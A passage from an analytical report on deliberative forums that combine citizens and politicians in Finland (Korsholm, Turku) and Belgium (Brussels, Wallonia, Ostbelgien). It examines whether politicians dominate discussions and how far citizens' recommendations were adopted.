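The Finnish study of 2018 concerned a possible merger between Korsholm, a municipality of about 19,000 people in western Finland, and the neighbouring city of Vasa. Korsholm's council voted 26 to 17 in autumn 2017 to open merger talks. Most people in Korsholm speak Swedish and most in Vasa speak Finnish, so a merger would have turned Korsholm's Swedish-speaking majority into a minority. Korsholm's residents were split, with 48 per cent against and 44 per cent in favour.

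Strandberg, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *When citizens met politicians*, studied three discussion events that the municipality held as part of its official consultation. The events had 225 participants in 22 groups, though some people came more than once. A trained graduate student facilitated each group, which talked for about two hours. The researchers assigned people to groups by lot, with roughly one politician to every three citizens. They could not create citizen-only groups, because an official hearing had to give every citizen the same chance to meet politicians.

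Anyone could attend, so the citizens were volunteers. A companion article by the same team, *Democratically Sustainable Local Development?* (2021), compares 117 of the participants with 6,235 residents. Three quarters of the participants were men, compared with 46 per cent of the residents, and just over half were 65 or older, compared with 27 per cent. The municipality was divided over the merger, but most participants opposed it. On a scale from 0 (entirely against) to 10 (entirely in favour), they averaged 2.87 and the residents 4.87.

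The researchers transcribed the discussions and coded 3,404 speech acts, or about 155 per group. The average Korsholm group made more contributions in two hours than the Irish note-takers recorded for the whole Convention in an average weekend. This makes it more likely that the note-takers left out most of the Irish talk.

Politicians accounted for a larger share of the speech acts and words than of the participants. Strandberg and colleagues point out that citizens often put questions to them. That alone can create a large imbalance. If a group's 155 contributions include 30 questions from citizens and 30 answers from politicians, and participants share the other 95 in proportion to seats, politicians with 25 per cent of the seats make about 54 contributions, or 35 per cent, even though their extra contributions are all answers. Such answers can still shape a discussion, because a person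 who supplies most of the facts also chooses which ones to supply.

Politicians probably spoke more than citizens because people wanted to hear from them and because they knew the subject. This explanation is more plausible because men, who outnumbered women by about three to one, did not take more than their share of the talk. The facilitators and rules may have restrained the men, but they did not close the gap between politicians and citizens.

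The researchers also scored each speech act for what they call deliberative quality, which includes giving reasons, referring to outside evidence and being polite. Politicians scored higher, with the widest gaps on reasons and evidence. Women generally scored higher than men, who were more often negative or uncivil. Speakers score well for habits that people pick up in council meetings, but the scores don't measure whether an argument was correct or new to the group. A resident who describes a long wait for an ambulance without citing a source would probably score lower than a councillor who quotes the budget, but may tell the group more.

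In the survey afterwards, citizens and politicians gave similar ratings of how equal the discussion had been, although the transcripts show that the politicians talked more. Either the citizens did not notice the imbalance, or they thought it reasonable for the people with the answers to talk more. The citizens were also more likely than the politicians to report hearing new facts.

Little else changed over the two hours. Afterwards, citizens were slightly less sure that they knew more about politics than most people, and slightly more convinced that voting makes a difference. In the companion article, average trust in the municipal council fell from 5.34 to 5.13 on a ten-point scale, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Because there was no citizen-only group for comparison, there is no way to tell whether these shifts came from the politicians, the other citizens or the subject.

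### Turku, 2020

Turku's citizens' panel did allow a comparison between groups with and without politicians. The city was preparing a new master plan for its centre and organised the panel with researchers to discuss transport there. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues report in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* that the organisers wrote to a random sample of 12,000 residents and offered 50 euros for taking part. The panel drew 171 people, 1.4 per cent of those invited, and they were better educated than the population. Because of the pandemic, the discussions were held online, in May 2020.

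Before the event, members received a briefing with three scenarios for making the city carbon-neutral, which differed in how radically they would change transport policy. The researchers then randomly assigned the citizens to 21 small groups. Ten groups, with 87 citizens, had no politicians. The other eleven, with 84 citizens, each had two councillors from different parties, except for one group that had a single councillor. The parties chose the councillors, most of whom volunteered because they were interested in traffic and planning. Councillors made up 11 per cent of the whole panel but 20 per cent of the people in the mixed groups.

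Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2022), in *Can politicians and citizens deliberate together?*, found that citizens' opinions on transport changed during the panel, with no difference found between groups with and without politicians. Citizens in both kinds of group also gave the discussions similar ratings, including for how well everyone was included. The study concludes that politicians can deliberate with citizens without harming the discussion, at least when politicians are a clear minority in the small groups.

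Among citizens in the mixed groups, 77 per cent agreed that the councillors' presence had helped them understand the topic. But Värttö and colleagues report that citizens who sat with councillors learned no more than the others. Both findings can be true, because citizens without a councillor may have learned the same things from the briefing or from one another, and people tend to credit whoever explained something to them. Some may also have agreed out of politeness. The 77 per cent figure is better evidence that citizens liked having councillors there than that the councillors taught them anything.

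### What 21 groups can and cannot exclude

A null result is compatible with small effects as well as with no effect. The larger the experiment, the smaller the effects it can rule out. The Turku experiment had 171 citizens, but people in the same group hear the same remarks, so their answers become more alike and carry less information than independent answers would. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With *m* people in each group, *n* answers carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For groups of eight, Turku's 171 answers are equivalent to about 127 independent answers if ρ is 0.05 and about 71 if ρ is 0.2.

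An experiment of this size would usually miss a modest effect. If it compared only the final answers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation when ρ is 0.05, or two thirds of a standard deviation when ρ is 0.2. That is a point or more on a question with a standard deviation of two points. Surveying the same people before and after makes the comparison more precise because it removes the differences they started with.

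In Turku, average trust in national political institutions, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.06 in the mixed groups and 0.09 in the citizen-only groups. The p-values that Värttö and colleagues publish imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.33 to +0.27 for the effect of including councillors, and the interval is somewhat wider after accounting for similarity among members of the same group. The results therefore make it unlikely that including councillors lowered citizens' trust by half a point relative to citizen-only groups, but they can't rule out a quarter of a point.

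The null result looks less secure on two other measures. External efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to citizens, rose by 0.12 on a four-point scale in the mixed groups and by 0.01 in the others. Satisfaction with how fairly and responsively the city makes decisions rose by 0.21 in the mixed groups and hardly changed in the others. Värttö and colleagues compare the two kinds of group at the end, find no significant difference on either measure, and conclude that politicians did not affect how these attitudes developed. But the mixed groups had started slightly lower on both measures. When the changes are compared instead, the gaps are roughly two and a half times their standard errors, above the usual significance threshold of about two. Two things weaken that result. Members of the same group resemble one another, and the chapter tests ten outcomes, some of which will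 differ by luck.

The same team, Herne, Grönlund and colleagues, had earlier reported such a difference in a conference abstract, *The development of civic virtues and perceptions of democratic governance*. Citizens who sat with politicians held more positive opinions of some representative institutions than those who did not. The team saw a drawback in this, because a panel that makes people think better of their representatives may be worse at training critical citizens. If the effect is real, citizens kept their own views on parking but left with a better opinion of the council, which a survey about transport would miss.

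Influence in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a Green councillor persuades one group to want fewer cars in the centre, and a councillor from another party persuades a second group to want more, the average across the mixed groups does not change. Turku's design made this more likely by seating two parties in nearly every mixed group, so that two persuasive councillors could offset each other within a group. If councillors swayed their groups strongly in different directions, the mixed groups' averages would be more spread out than those of the citizen-only groups. With only 11 and 10 groups to compare, though, the spread would have to be about twice as large for the difference to be statistically significant.

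The comparison also cannot detect influence that reached every group. The city helped organise the panel, and each of the three scenarios in the briefing was a route towards carbon neutrality. If that framing changed people's views, it did so equally in both kinds of group, so comparing them would not reveal it. There is no evidence that the city slanted the material, but control groups of this sort test only the councillors' influence in the discussion, not the influence of what officials decided beforehand.

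### Why the findings differ

| | Southampton, 2015 | Korsholm, 2018 | Turku, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Drawn from an online survey panel | Volunteers | Drawn from a random sample of residents |
| Politicians' share of mixed groups | 21%, then 17% | About 25% | 20% |
| Citizen-only comparison | Assembly in another city | None | 10 groups, assigned at random |
| Time together | Two weekends | Two hours | One online event |
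| Evidence on the discussion | Survey and observers | Transcripts and survey | Survey |
| Finding | A third reported domination, then fewer | Politicians spoke more than their share, but ratings of equality were similar | No difference between kinds of group |

Politicians held between a sixth and a quarter of the seats in the mixed groups in all three places. That range is too narrow for their share to explain much, and the studies can't show what happens when politicians hold half the seats or more.

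The way the researchers measured influence explains more. The clearest evidence of domination came from the Korsholm transcripts. Korsholm's survey showed no gap between citizens and politicians, just as Turku's showed none between mixed and citizen-only groups, so the Korsholm researchers would also have reported a reassuring result if they had relied on questionnaires. The findings from the two Finnish towns don't contradict each other, because Turku's opinion data concern persuasion rather than talk.

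The two events also took place at different stages of decision-making. Korsholm's council had already voted on the merger talks, and residents came to an official hearing to question the people responsible. Turku's councillors joined a discussion of scenarios for a plan that the council had yet to adopt. Värttö and colleagues recommend holding mixed panels before parties announce their positions, so that politicians are freer to change their minds. Politicians would also have less to defend at that stage and might talk less. But discussion of a contentious issue isn't necessarily heated, since most of Korsholm's participants agreed with one another about the merger.

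Having more time probably helps citizens, but the evidence is weak. Strandberg and colleagues cite the English project for the idea that politicians dominate one-off events more than repeated ones, where citizens have time to gain confidence. The Southampton survey fits that idea, but between the weekends the organisers had also rearranged the groups and two councillors had dropped out. Turku's single event also went better than would be expected if time were decisive.

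Facilitation is harder to compare. Students led the tables in both Southampton and Korsholm. The Southampton organisers saw the students' lack of expertise as an advantage, because a facilitator who knows little about the topic can't easily impose a view. But a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, reports better discussion in a later citizens' assembly on Brexit than in the two Democracy Matters assemblies. The researchers credited professional facilitators, though the later assembly also had a different subject and different members.

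The politicians in all three studies were local. Värttö and colleagues suggest that citizens in Turku may not have seen the councillors as very different from themselves, since councillors are less professional than national politicians and appear less in the news. A minister or well-known member of parliament might have had more effect on the same groups.

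## Brussels: parliamentary committees of citizens and MPs

The mixed groups in England and Finland each served a single project, and no council had to act on their proposals. In December 2019, two parliaments in Brussels made mixed "deliberative committees" part of their own procedures. Each committee seats 36 to 45 residents drawn by lot alongside 12 to 15 members of parliament (MPs), and the same MPs must later report on what became of the recommendations. The two are the parliament of the Brussels region and the French-speaking parliament, which consists of the regional parliament's French-speaking members and has narrower powers, in areas such as education and health care in French-speaking institutions.

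Vrydagh, Bottin and colleagues, some of whom had advised the parliaments on the design, trace the idea to Ireland's Convention (*Les commissions délibératives entre parlementaires et citoyens tirés au sort*, 2021). From 2016 the French-speaking Green party, Ecolo, proposed mixed committees with equal numbers of citizens and MPs in five Belgian assemblies, and was defeated each time. Opponents pointed out that Belgian law requires parliamentary committees to reflect the strength of the parties. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, objected that the word "mixed" put citizens and MPs on an equal footing.

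Ecolo joined the Brussels government after the 2019 elections. By then the parliament of Ostbelgien, Belgium's small German-speaking region, had set up a permanent citizens' council, which made the idea seem less strange. The Brussels regional parliament adopted the new committees by 60 votes to none, with 25 abstentions. The final version seated three citizens per MP instead of one per MP, but gave the citizens only an advisory vote.

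### From suggestion to reply

MPs can choose a committee's topic, or residents can suggest one. A suggestion needs 1,000 signatures from residents aged 16 or over, and once it has 100 it can collect the rest on the parliaments' website for up to a year. The parliament's president, advised by a group of senior MPs called the enlarged bureau, can reject a suggestion that is offensive, falls outside the parliament's powers or asks a closed question. The whole parliament then votes on whether to hold a committee. It can refuse a valid suggestion but must publish its reasons. The left-wing PTB wanted to make committees compulsory for valid suggestions, but the MPs drafting the rules rejected its amendments by 20 votes to 2.

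The parliament writes to 10,000 residents, chosen at random from the population register. The register includes foreign nationals and people aged 16 and 17, none of whom can vote in regional elections. From those who volunteer, a second draw fills 45 committee seats in the regional parliament or 36 in the French-speaking one, with quotas for sex, age, language, district and education. Citizens receive 73 euros a day, and the organisers provide childcare. Someone who speaks little French or Dutch can bring a relative or pair up with another member who shares their language.

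The MPs come from the standing committee that already handles the subject, 15 in the regional parliament and 12 in the French-speaking one. Politicians therefore have less room than in Ireland to join because they care about one topic. But El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025), in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, a study for Luxembourg's parliament, note that personal interest and party decisions also affect who takes part. These MPs also know the policy best and may have helped to make it.

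The biodiversity committee of 2022 followed the usual timetable. Its official report, *Rapport de la commission délibérative chargée de formuler des recommandations* (Hoessen and Van Goidsenhoven, 2022), gives the dates. Members met on a Thursday evening in April to learn the procedure and spent that Saturday with experts, including an ecologist, a property developers' association and a housing rights group. Two weeks later they spent a weekend in small groups, voting on their best ideas and writing them up on cards. They amended and voted on the recommendations on 21 May, and met on the evening of 31 May to present the report.

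With three citizens for each MP, a small group of seven or eight has about six citizens and two MPs. An outside firm provides the facilitators. A support committee of eight proposes how to run the sessions and checks that the information is balanced. Four of its members are specialists in citizen participation, two know the topic and two are parliamentary staff.

The standing committee has six months to reply to the recommendations, or nine if the report has to go to a different committee. It must explain which ones it has taken up and which it has not. MPs and ministers then go through the recommendations one by one in front of the citizens, who discuss the answers among themselves and tell the meeting where they are dissatisfied.

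### Why citizens and MPs vote separately

Article 33 of the Belgian constitution allows only the bodies it provides for to exercise public power, and a group of people drawn by lot is not one of them. The federal parliament had no majority for changing this. The Brussels MPs therefore changed only their internal rules, which nobody can challenge before the Council of State. Under those rules, citizens first cast a secret, advisory vote on each recommendation. The MPs then vote in public, and their majority decides.

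If most of the citizens support a recommendation and most of the MPs oppose it or abstain, the MPs must give their reasons. They must also do so when most citizens reject a recommendation that most MPs approve. Suppose all 45 citizens back a proposal and eight of the 15 MPs vote against it. The proposal fails, and the MPs must explain why they opposed it. In a joint vote, it would have passed by 52 to 8 if the other seven MPs had supported it, and by 45 to 15 if they had opposed it. Citizens hold three quarters of the seats, but this majority helps them only in the discussion.

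The duty to explain applies only to the final vote. If MPs persuade a discussion group to weaken a proposal, citizens and MPs may both approve the result, and nobody has to explain the change. An MP who dislikes a proposal can therefore avoid rejecting it publicly by getting it weakened beforehand.

Unlike Ireland's Convention, the Brussels committees record citizens' and MPs' votes on each recommendation separately, which helps researchers study influence. But frequent agreement between the two groups could mean either that MPs listened to the citizens or that the discussion tables had already dropped whatever MPs would not accept.

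Reuchamps explains in *Belgium's experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy* that the secret ballot protects citizens from pressure. MPs lack this protection because they vote publicly, which lets both their constituents and their party leaders see how they voted. Members of DéFI, one of the governing parties, had argued that MPs should vote secretly too.

### What happened in the meetings

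The official evaluations are very positive. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *New form of Citizens Assembly* (2023), a short paper whose three authors include two staff of the French-speaking parliament, gives averages for the first five committees. In these, 95 per cent of MPs thought the citizens had contributed to effective and constructive discussions, 82 per cent of citizens felt they understood the political system better, and 97 per cent of all participants said the debates were respectful and took everyone's opinion into account.

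These figures are weak evidence of who influenced whom, because an MP who got everything they wanted would have good reason to call the discussion constructive. Korsholm's survey likewise did not show the imbalance found in the transcripts. In the interview *An incredible instrument*, Magali Plovie, the Ecolo politician who proposed the model, says that almost 90 per cent of citizens left the first committees with a better image of MPs and politics. That may be a benefit, but it doesn't show that citizens weren't following the MPs' lead.

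In questionnaires, participants reported difficulties with citizens' understanding of the process and with the role of the MPs, according to the OECD's *Deliberative Committees (Commissions délibératives)*, an official case entry from November 2022. The organisers dealt with the first by adding preparatory sessions for citizens alone and by moving discussion out of the plenary, where MPs had too much control. The parliaments had not resolved the difficulty over the MPs' role.

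For *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*, Simon and Vrydagh (2023) observed committees and interviewed 14 people, among them eight MPs, two officials and two practitioners who had worked on the process. They found that some MPs had disproportionate influence on the discussion because they knew the subject better and had more practice in debate. MPs were often unsure whether to steer the group with their expertise or to listen, and the official handbook did not specify which they should do. Simon and Vrydagh question how far the recommendations can count as the citizens' own ideas.

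None of the article's 14 interviewees was a lottery member, and the article gives no count of who spoke. Its evidence therefore suggests domination in the committees but does not show how large it was. It also does not establish capture, since MPs can use their superior knowledge legitimately, for example to explain that a proposal falls under federal law.

The biodiversity report records one round of questions after expert talks in which three MPs and three citizens spoke, although there were three times as many citizens. Six questions are too few to prove anything, but they fit the organisers' view that MPs do best in plenary. The report also lists amendments that members suggested to the draft recommendations. Two of them softened the draft. One asked parliament only to consider giving legal force to the environment agency's maps, where the draft had demanded it, and the other encouraged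 canal users to travel at set times rather than compelling them. A third strengthened the draft by making companies audit their lighting, where the draft had only called for raising awareness. The report does not name who suggested each amendment, so it is impossible to tell whether the softer ones came from MPs.

Experts could also shape the recommendations. When a citizen asked about plans to widen the Brussels ring road, a speaker replied that such projects no longer made sense, and the draft recommendations then called for opposing the plan. The citizen may already have opposed the widening.

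When members returned to the plenary to vote, Simon and Vrydagh saw MPs follow their party's line and argue at length over wording, which bored the citizens. Party-line voting happens within the committee, but it is not capture, because MPs overrule the citizens openly and the citizens' own votes stay on record. It suggests, however, that the discussions influenced MPs less than the favorable evaluations imply.

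### The Josaphat site

The clearest attempt at capture took place outside the committee room. Josaphat is an overgrown 16-hectare former rail yard between the municipalities of Schaerbeek and Evere. The Brussels Times' *Brussels Government dispute over Josaphat housing project* describes how building homes there divided the governing coalition, with Ecolo opposing the Socialist Party (PS) and wanting to protect the site.

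Residents brought the site to parliament through a suggestion with 1,108 signatures, which asked for a committee on real citizen participation "to defend biodiversity in Brussels and the Josaphat wasteland". According to the official report, the bureau accepted it in February 2021. In February 2022, long after the two-month limit in the rules, parliament voted by 69 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to set up a committee on a different topic, biodiversity in the city, taking account of the city's different functions. The new title left out Josaphat and made wildlife one of several demands on land, alongside housing, the economy and traffic.

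Parliament had a case for rewording the suggestion. The rules call for general topics, and a committee whose title commits it to defending a site has little left to discuss. But parliament did not consult the people who wrote the suggestion, and they disowned the committee. This let parliament control the agenda from outside the committee, before any lottery member had been chosen.

During the discussions, citizens drafted a recommendation to protect the Josaphat site. According to Simon and Vrydagh, this upset Socialist MPs, who pressed the head of the facilitation team to have facilitators tell participants that Josaphat was not up for discussion and that no recommendation could mention it. The facilitators refused.

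The proposal was number 14 of the 22 drafts sent to members on 17 May. Under it, the region would keep the whole site, give it special heritage status and develop green corridors around it. According to the draft, observers had recorded more than 1,200 species there. It also acknowledged that Brussels was short of affordable housing, with 50,000 households waiting for social homes.

So the Socialists' best argument was already in the text. If their MPs had pressed it at the tables and changed the citizens' minds, that would have been persuasion. A ban from the facilitators would have removed the site without anyone having to argue for building on it. Citizens might also have seen the ban as a neutral rule of procedure, since it would have come from the people responsible for fairness.

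The attempt failed because the facilitators refused. They worked for an outside firm, so refusing was probably easier for them than it would have been for parliament's own staff, though a firm that wants another contract is not fully independent either. The MPs still had their binding vote. Simon and Vrydagh do not report how the vote on Josaphat went, but a rejection would at least have been public and would have required reasons if most citizens had been in favour.

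Researchers learned of this pressure by interviewing people who worked behind the scenes. Counting speech acts would not have revealed it, nor would surveying the citizens, who may never have known about it. Other attempts to apply pressure, especially successful ones, may have left no evidence.

### Homelessness and 5G

Parliament also reworded the suggestion that led to the committee on homelessness, again without consulting the people who had proposed it, and they too withdrew their support. Such rewording weakens one of the model's main attractions, that residents can put a subject on parliament's agenda. The lottery members may still deliberate freely, but MPs have written the question they discuss.

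The first committee, in 2021, dealt with 5G mobile networks, which were unpopular with Ecolo's voters. Some journalists and politicians accused Ecolo of using the committee to escape responsibility for introducing the networks. If they were right, Ecolo did not need to influence the citizens, because it could benefit from any recommendation as long as the decision no longer looked like its own.

That would be a political use of the committee by people outside it, but it would amount to capture only if the choice of question also steered the answer. Plovie describes the topic as the criteria for rolling out 5G, which suggests that members discussed how to introduce it more than whether to. But a regional government may reasonably ask citizens what conditions to place on a technology it already expects to allow, and the critics included Ecolo's rivals.

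### Wallonia's committee

The parliament of Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking southern region, copied the model and held its first committee in early 2024. Thirty citizens and ten MPs spent five days discussing the crisis of democracy. Victor Lauret and Stephen Boucher, whose firm, Dreamocracy, facilitated the committee, described it in Democracy Technologies. They are partly reviewing their own work, but they give useful detail on what MPs did with the recommendations.

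The facilitators asked the MPs to say openly when they thought a proposal was irrelevant or unworkable, so that the group could look for a solution. One MP warned that colleagues would wonder what the committee wanted them to do with a recommendation that seemed far-fetched. The warning may have helped citizens write something parliament could use, or it may have taught them to propose only what parliament would accept.

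Lauret and Boucher themselves warn that the final stage can favour MPs, who, unlike citizens, are used to amending texts. They add that the parliamentary chamber where the committee met, with its fixed tables and individual microphones, can intimidate shy people. They recommend experienced facilitators and some time for citizens to talk without MPs present.

The mixed design seems to have helped the recommendations afterwards. When they reached a parliamentary committee and then the full parliament in April, every MP who had taken part spoke in their favour. The chair, Marie-Martine Schyns, promised that the members would be "the guardians of the recommendations" after the June elections. But giving a speech takes little effort, and MPs who lost their seats could not keep the promise.

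### What became of the recommendations

| Topic | Parliament | Citizens and MPs |
|---|---|---|
| 5G | Brussels region | 45 and 15 |
| Homelessness | Brussels region | 45 and 15 |
| Biodiversity | Brussels region | 45 and 15 |
| Citizens' role in a crisis | French-speaking Brussels | 36 and 12 |
| Training that combines school and work | French-speaking Brussels | 36 and 12 |
| Crisis of democracy | Wallonia | 30 and 10 |

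At least six committees have met, five in Brussels by March 2023 and one in Wallonia. The French-speaking parliament's two committees had the least room to make a difference. Simon and Vrydagh note that this parliament could do little about crisis management and that its committee on the subject excluded Dutch speakers. The training committee dealt with a technical matter that attracted little public attention.

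The best figure on uptake comes from the OECD entry, according to which parliament and government were implementing about 69 per cent of the recommendations. Lauret and Boucher say that the French authorities took up only 12 per cent of the measures from the climate convention of 2019–2020, a citizen-only assembly, unchanged. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the Brussels figure can include recommendations that were altered a good deal.

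The Brussels figure also covers only recommendations that MPs had already approved. Any proposal that most of them opposed had failed in the binding vote, so it could not count as a recommendation that parliament later ignored. A citizen-only assembly has no such filter, so proposals that most MPs oppose lower its score. The OECD entry appeared less than six months after the biodiversity committee presented its report, before the deadline for a reply. Nobody has published a comparison with what the parties had planned to do anyway.

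It is unclear whether any committee met in Brussels in 2025 or 2026. The rules barred new ones in the nine months before the June 2024 election. The Belgian research centre CRISP (2026) reports that after the election the regional parliament resumed work without a new government, and the 2019 government stayed on to handle current business. Such a government is poorly placed to act on new recommendations.

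The model still exists on paper. El Herfi and colleagues listed the Brussels and Walloon committees among Europe's lasting mechanisms in October 2025, and the Parlement de Wallonie promised in its 2024–25 annual report to make its own committees easier to hold. Reuchamps warned at the start that a new majority could stop calling the Brussels committees, or abolish them, since they rest only on parliament's internal rules.

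## Ostbelgien: a citizens' council that meets the parliament afterwards

When Wallonia's parliament adopted mixed committees in 2020, the opposition wanted citizens to deliberate without MPs because it feared a power imbalance, Sautter and Reuchamps report in *The Belgian experiments of deliberative democracy*. Its model was Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of about 77,000 people, whose parliament had set up a permanent citizens' dialogue the year before. There, a standing council of citizens drawn by lot chooses a topic, and a separate assembly, also drawn by lot, writes recommendations without politicians. Only afterwards do the citizens meet MPs and the responsible minister in a parliamentary committee. Ostbelgien therefore has a mixed process more than a mixed body, since citizens and politicians never draft or vote as one group.

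Wallonia's governing parties objected that in their much larger region many citizens would drop out rather than travel to repeated meetings. Some MPs also expected politicians who had got to know the citizens to work harder for the recommendations.

### The council, the assemblies and the secretary

Parliament passed the decree unanimously on 25 February 2019. Niessen and Reuchamps (2020) go through the decree's articles in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. Both were among the 14 experts who drafted the model, and they acknowledge that politicians and experts designed it without public input.

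The organisers draw the Citizens' Council's 24 members by lot from people who have already served in an assembly. Under the original decree, a term lasted 18 months, and a third of the members changed every six months. The council looks for consensus and, if it can't reach one, decides by a two-thirds majority of those present. Its chair serves for six months at most, and men and women alternate in the post.

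No assembly had met yet, so the first council could not consist of former assembly members. Instead, each of the six parties in parliament appointed one member, six more came from a citizens' panel on childcare that had met in 2017, and the organisers drew 12 from the general population. Party appointees held a quarter of the seats when the council chose its first topic, health care, in November 2019. With all 24 members present, a two-thirds vote needed 16, so the other 18 could outvote the party appointees.

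Each topic gets a new assembly of 25 to 50 residents aged 16 or over, foreign nationals included. MPs, ministers, mayors and local councillors cannot serve. The council can also exclude someone with a very high personal interest in the topic, who may appeal to the Bureau, the group of senior MPs that runs parliament's business. Assemblies aim for consensus, but if they can't reach it, they can decide by a four-fifths majority and attach minority opinions to the final document. If 30 members vote, seven opponents can block a recommendation, so assemblies may drop contentious ideas before any politician sees them.

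The permanent secretary organises all this and helps citizens hold parliament to account, but is also a member of the parliament's staff, appointed by its most senior official. The council supervises the secretary's work and can issue guidelines. The secretary attends council meetings as an adviser, prepares and carries out decisions, manages the budget and reports on what the politicians have done.

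### Who chooses the topic

Under the original decree, each parliamentary group and the government could suggest up to three topics a year. Any two council members could also suggest one, as could 100 residents together. The council chose among the suggestions, worded the question and set the assembly's size, timetable and budget. A topic outside the region's powers needed the Bureau's permission. These rules gave citizens more control over the agenda than they had in Brussels, where parliament turned a suggestion about one threatened site into a general question about biodiversity.

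Five years later parliament amended the decree. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that parliament dropped the 100-signature rule, because few suggestions met it, and cut the number of assemblies, previously one to three a year, to five per parliamentary term. At least one topic must now come from the Bureau. Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster BRF, reports that the council will be able to choose from three proposals and that all parties supported the amendments.

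MPs wanted the change so they could ask for citizens' advice on upcoming decisions. Advice at that stage is more likely to be useful, because the government still has to settle the details. But when ministers are already working on a topic, more recommendations will also count as "adopted", whether or not the citizens changed anything. Velghe and colleagues, who have observed the process since it began and include several of its designers, welcome the change but say that parliament's control over the agenda should be monitored.

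Residents can still influence the agenda. BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027* reports that they can propose topics and vote on them until 18 December 2026. The council checks which proposals are admissible and considers the votes when it chooses, but does not have to follow the result.

### Three meetings and a duty to give reasons

Once an assembly has finished, the Bureau passes the assembly's recommendations to the responsible parliamentary committee. At a first public meeting, a delegation of citizens presents them to the MPs and the minister. The committee and the minister then write an opinion on each recommendation, stating whether and how they will carry it out, and they must justify every rejection. They discuss this opinion with the citizens at a second public meeting. A third meeting, a year later, covers what has happened since.

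MPs need not adopt the citizens' recommendations, since the constitution leaves that decision to them, but the Ostbelgien process does leave a useful record. The citizens' text is finished and public before the MPs answer it, so anyone can compare the two. In Brussels, citizens and MPs write the text together and then vote on it separately.

The duty to give reasons applies only to rejections, however, so a committee that replaces a proposal with something quite different can avoid the duty by calling this partial support. The committees have usually explained such changes anyway, but the label makes a refusal look milder than it is.

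The procedure is also slow. According to *Ausschuss IV*, a committee record of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, the sixth assembly submitted its recommendations on teaching emotional skills in schools in November 2024. The third meeting took place in February 2026, and the full parliament adopted the final report on 30 March.

### What became of the recommendations

Eight assemblies have now met, and the most detailed evidence concerns the first two, on care and inclusive education. *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, a 2024 workshop paper by Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, sorts every recommendation by the response it received in parliament's final reports.

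| Response | Care | Inclusive education | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Partial support, minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Partial support, major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| "Exists already", with a promise to improve it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| "Exists already", nothing further needed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 | 44 |

Politicians fully or partly supported 26 of the 44 recommendations, or 59 per cent, but accepted only eight unchanged. The care column omits one of the assembly's 14 recommendations. It may be the proposal to give patients easier access to their files, which the paper discusses among the refusals because the region had no power over the matter.

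The eight unchanged recommendations are probably the weakest evidence of influence, although they look like the clearest successes. Gebauer and colleagues define impact as altering or proposing legislation that politicians had not already passed or planned. By their account, three of the eight matched reforms already under way, two in teacher training and one in carers' working conditions. Three more, on communication with the public, reflected the government's plans even though it had not explicitly foreseen them. At most two might have added something new to the government's plans.

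Public accounts give the citizens more credit. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on the German advocacy site Bürgerrat, says that the care assembly's call for better working conditions led the government to set staffing standards, and that care salaries rose by about 12 per cent on average. But Gebauer and colleagues found that reforms in this area were already in progress. The assembly may have made the pay rise larger or faster, but nobody has shown that it did.

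The partly supported recommendations are more informative, because they show where citizens and politicians disagreed. The care assembly worried that young people preferred to train as nurses in neighbouring Germany, and proposed several kinds of course that students could easily move between. The government and parliament replied that they could not act without Belgium's other language communities and feared for the quality of the training. Instead, they offered easier entry for students who already held a lower care qualification. The assembly also proposed involving care home residents in running the homes. Politicians accepted the principle but wanted to apply it only to future projects.

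Refusals are also a poor guide to how much power the citizens had. Most of the nine refused proposals, such as themed days on inclusion, were ones that politicians considered symbolic or already covered by broader recommendations. An assembly that asked for less could have had a larger share of its proposals accepted without having more influence.

The Bürgerrat article summarises a report on the years 2019 to 2024, which found that 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies had an effect, including seven on care and 20 on housing. That leaves 14 for inclusive education and digital skills together, but Gebauer and colleagues count 17 fully or partly supported recommendations on inclusive education alone. The gap suggests either that some supported recommendations led to nothing or that the two counts use different criteria.

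Housing is the best case for real influence, with 20 successes among the 45 proposals reported in *45 ideas on the future of housing*. Wallonia had only recently transferred its powers over housing to Ostbelgien, and MPs were still working out a policy when the assembly met, which gave the citizens a better chance of influencing it. But a parliamentary working group was also studying housing at the time, and some of its proposals resembled the citizens', so some of the 20 successes may not be due to the citizens.

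Carnegie UK (2026), a charity's short case study of the model, calls its results compelling and cites a ban on smartphones in schools. An assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and a total ban took effect in 2025. This sequence is consistent with citizens having influenced the ban, but the study does not compare the ban with what the government was already planning. Its count of six assemblies was also out of date by July 2026.

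### How the joint meetings went

In the first round, some council members met an elected official to discuss dual training, which combines work and school. They found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage" and resigned from the council. At the parliamentary meeting on the final report, others accused them of giving up, and the citizen who had argued for dual training blamed the politicians for "sheer unwillingness".

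Politicians responded by inviting the council to committee meetings more often. According to Velghe and colleagues, this grew into regular informal talks between council representatives, ministers and committee chairs, which the decree had not required. Council members told the observers that they now felt valued and listened to.

Gebauer and colleagues report no major discontent over the second assembly's recommendations, although politicians refused nearly a third of them, compared with none or one of the first assembly's. The citizens may have found the reasons convincing, since the meetings exist so that politicians can explain refusals face to face. They may also have become less willing to press politicians they had come to know.

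For the second assembly, the committees sent their replies to the citizens before the meeting, which they had not done for the first. Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues (2022), in *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue*, found that this left the citizens better prepared to respond. Some citizens were sceptical and explained their reasoning again, but there was too little time to discuss the disagreements in depth.

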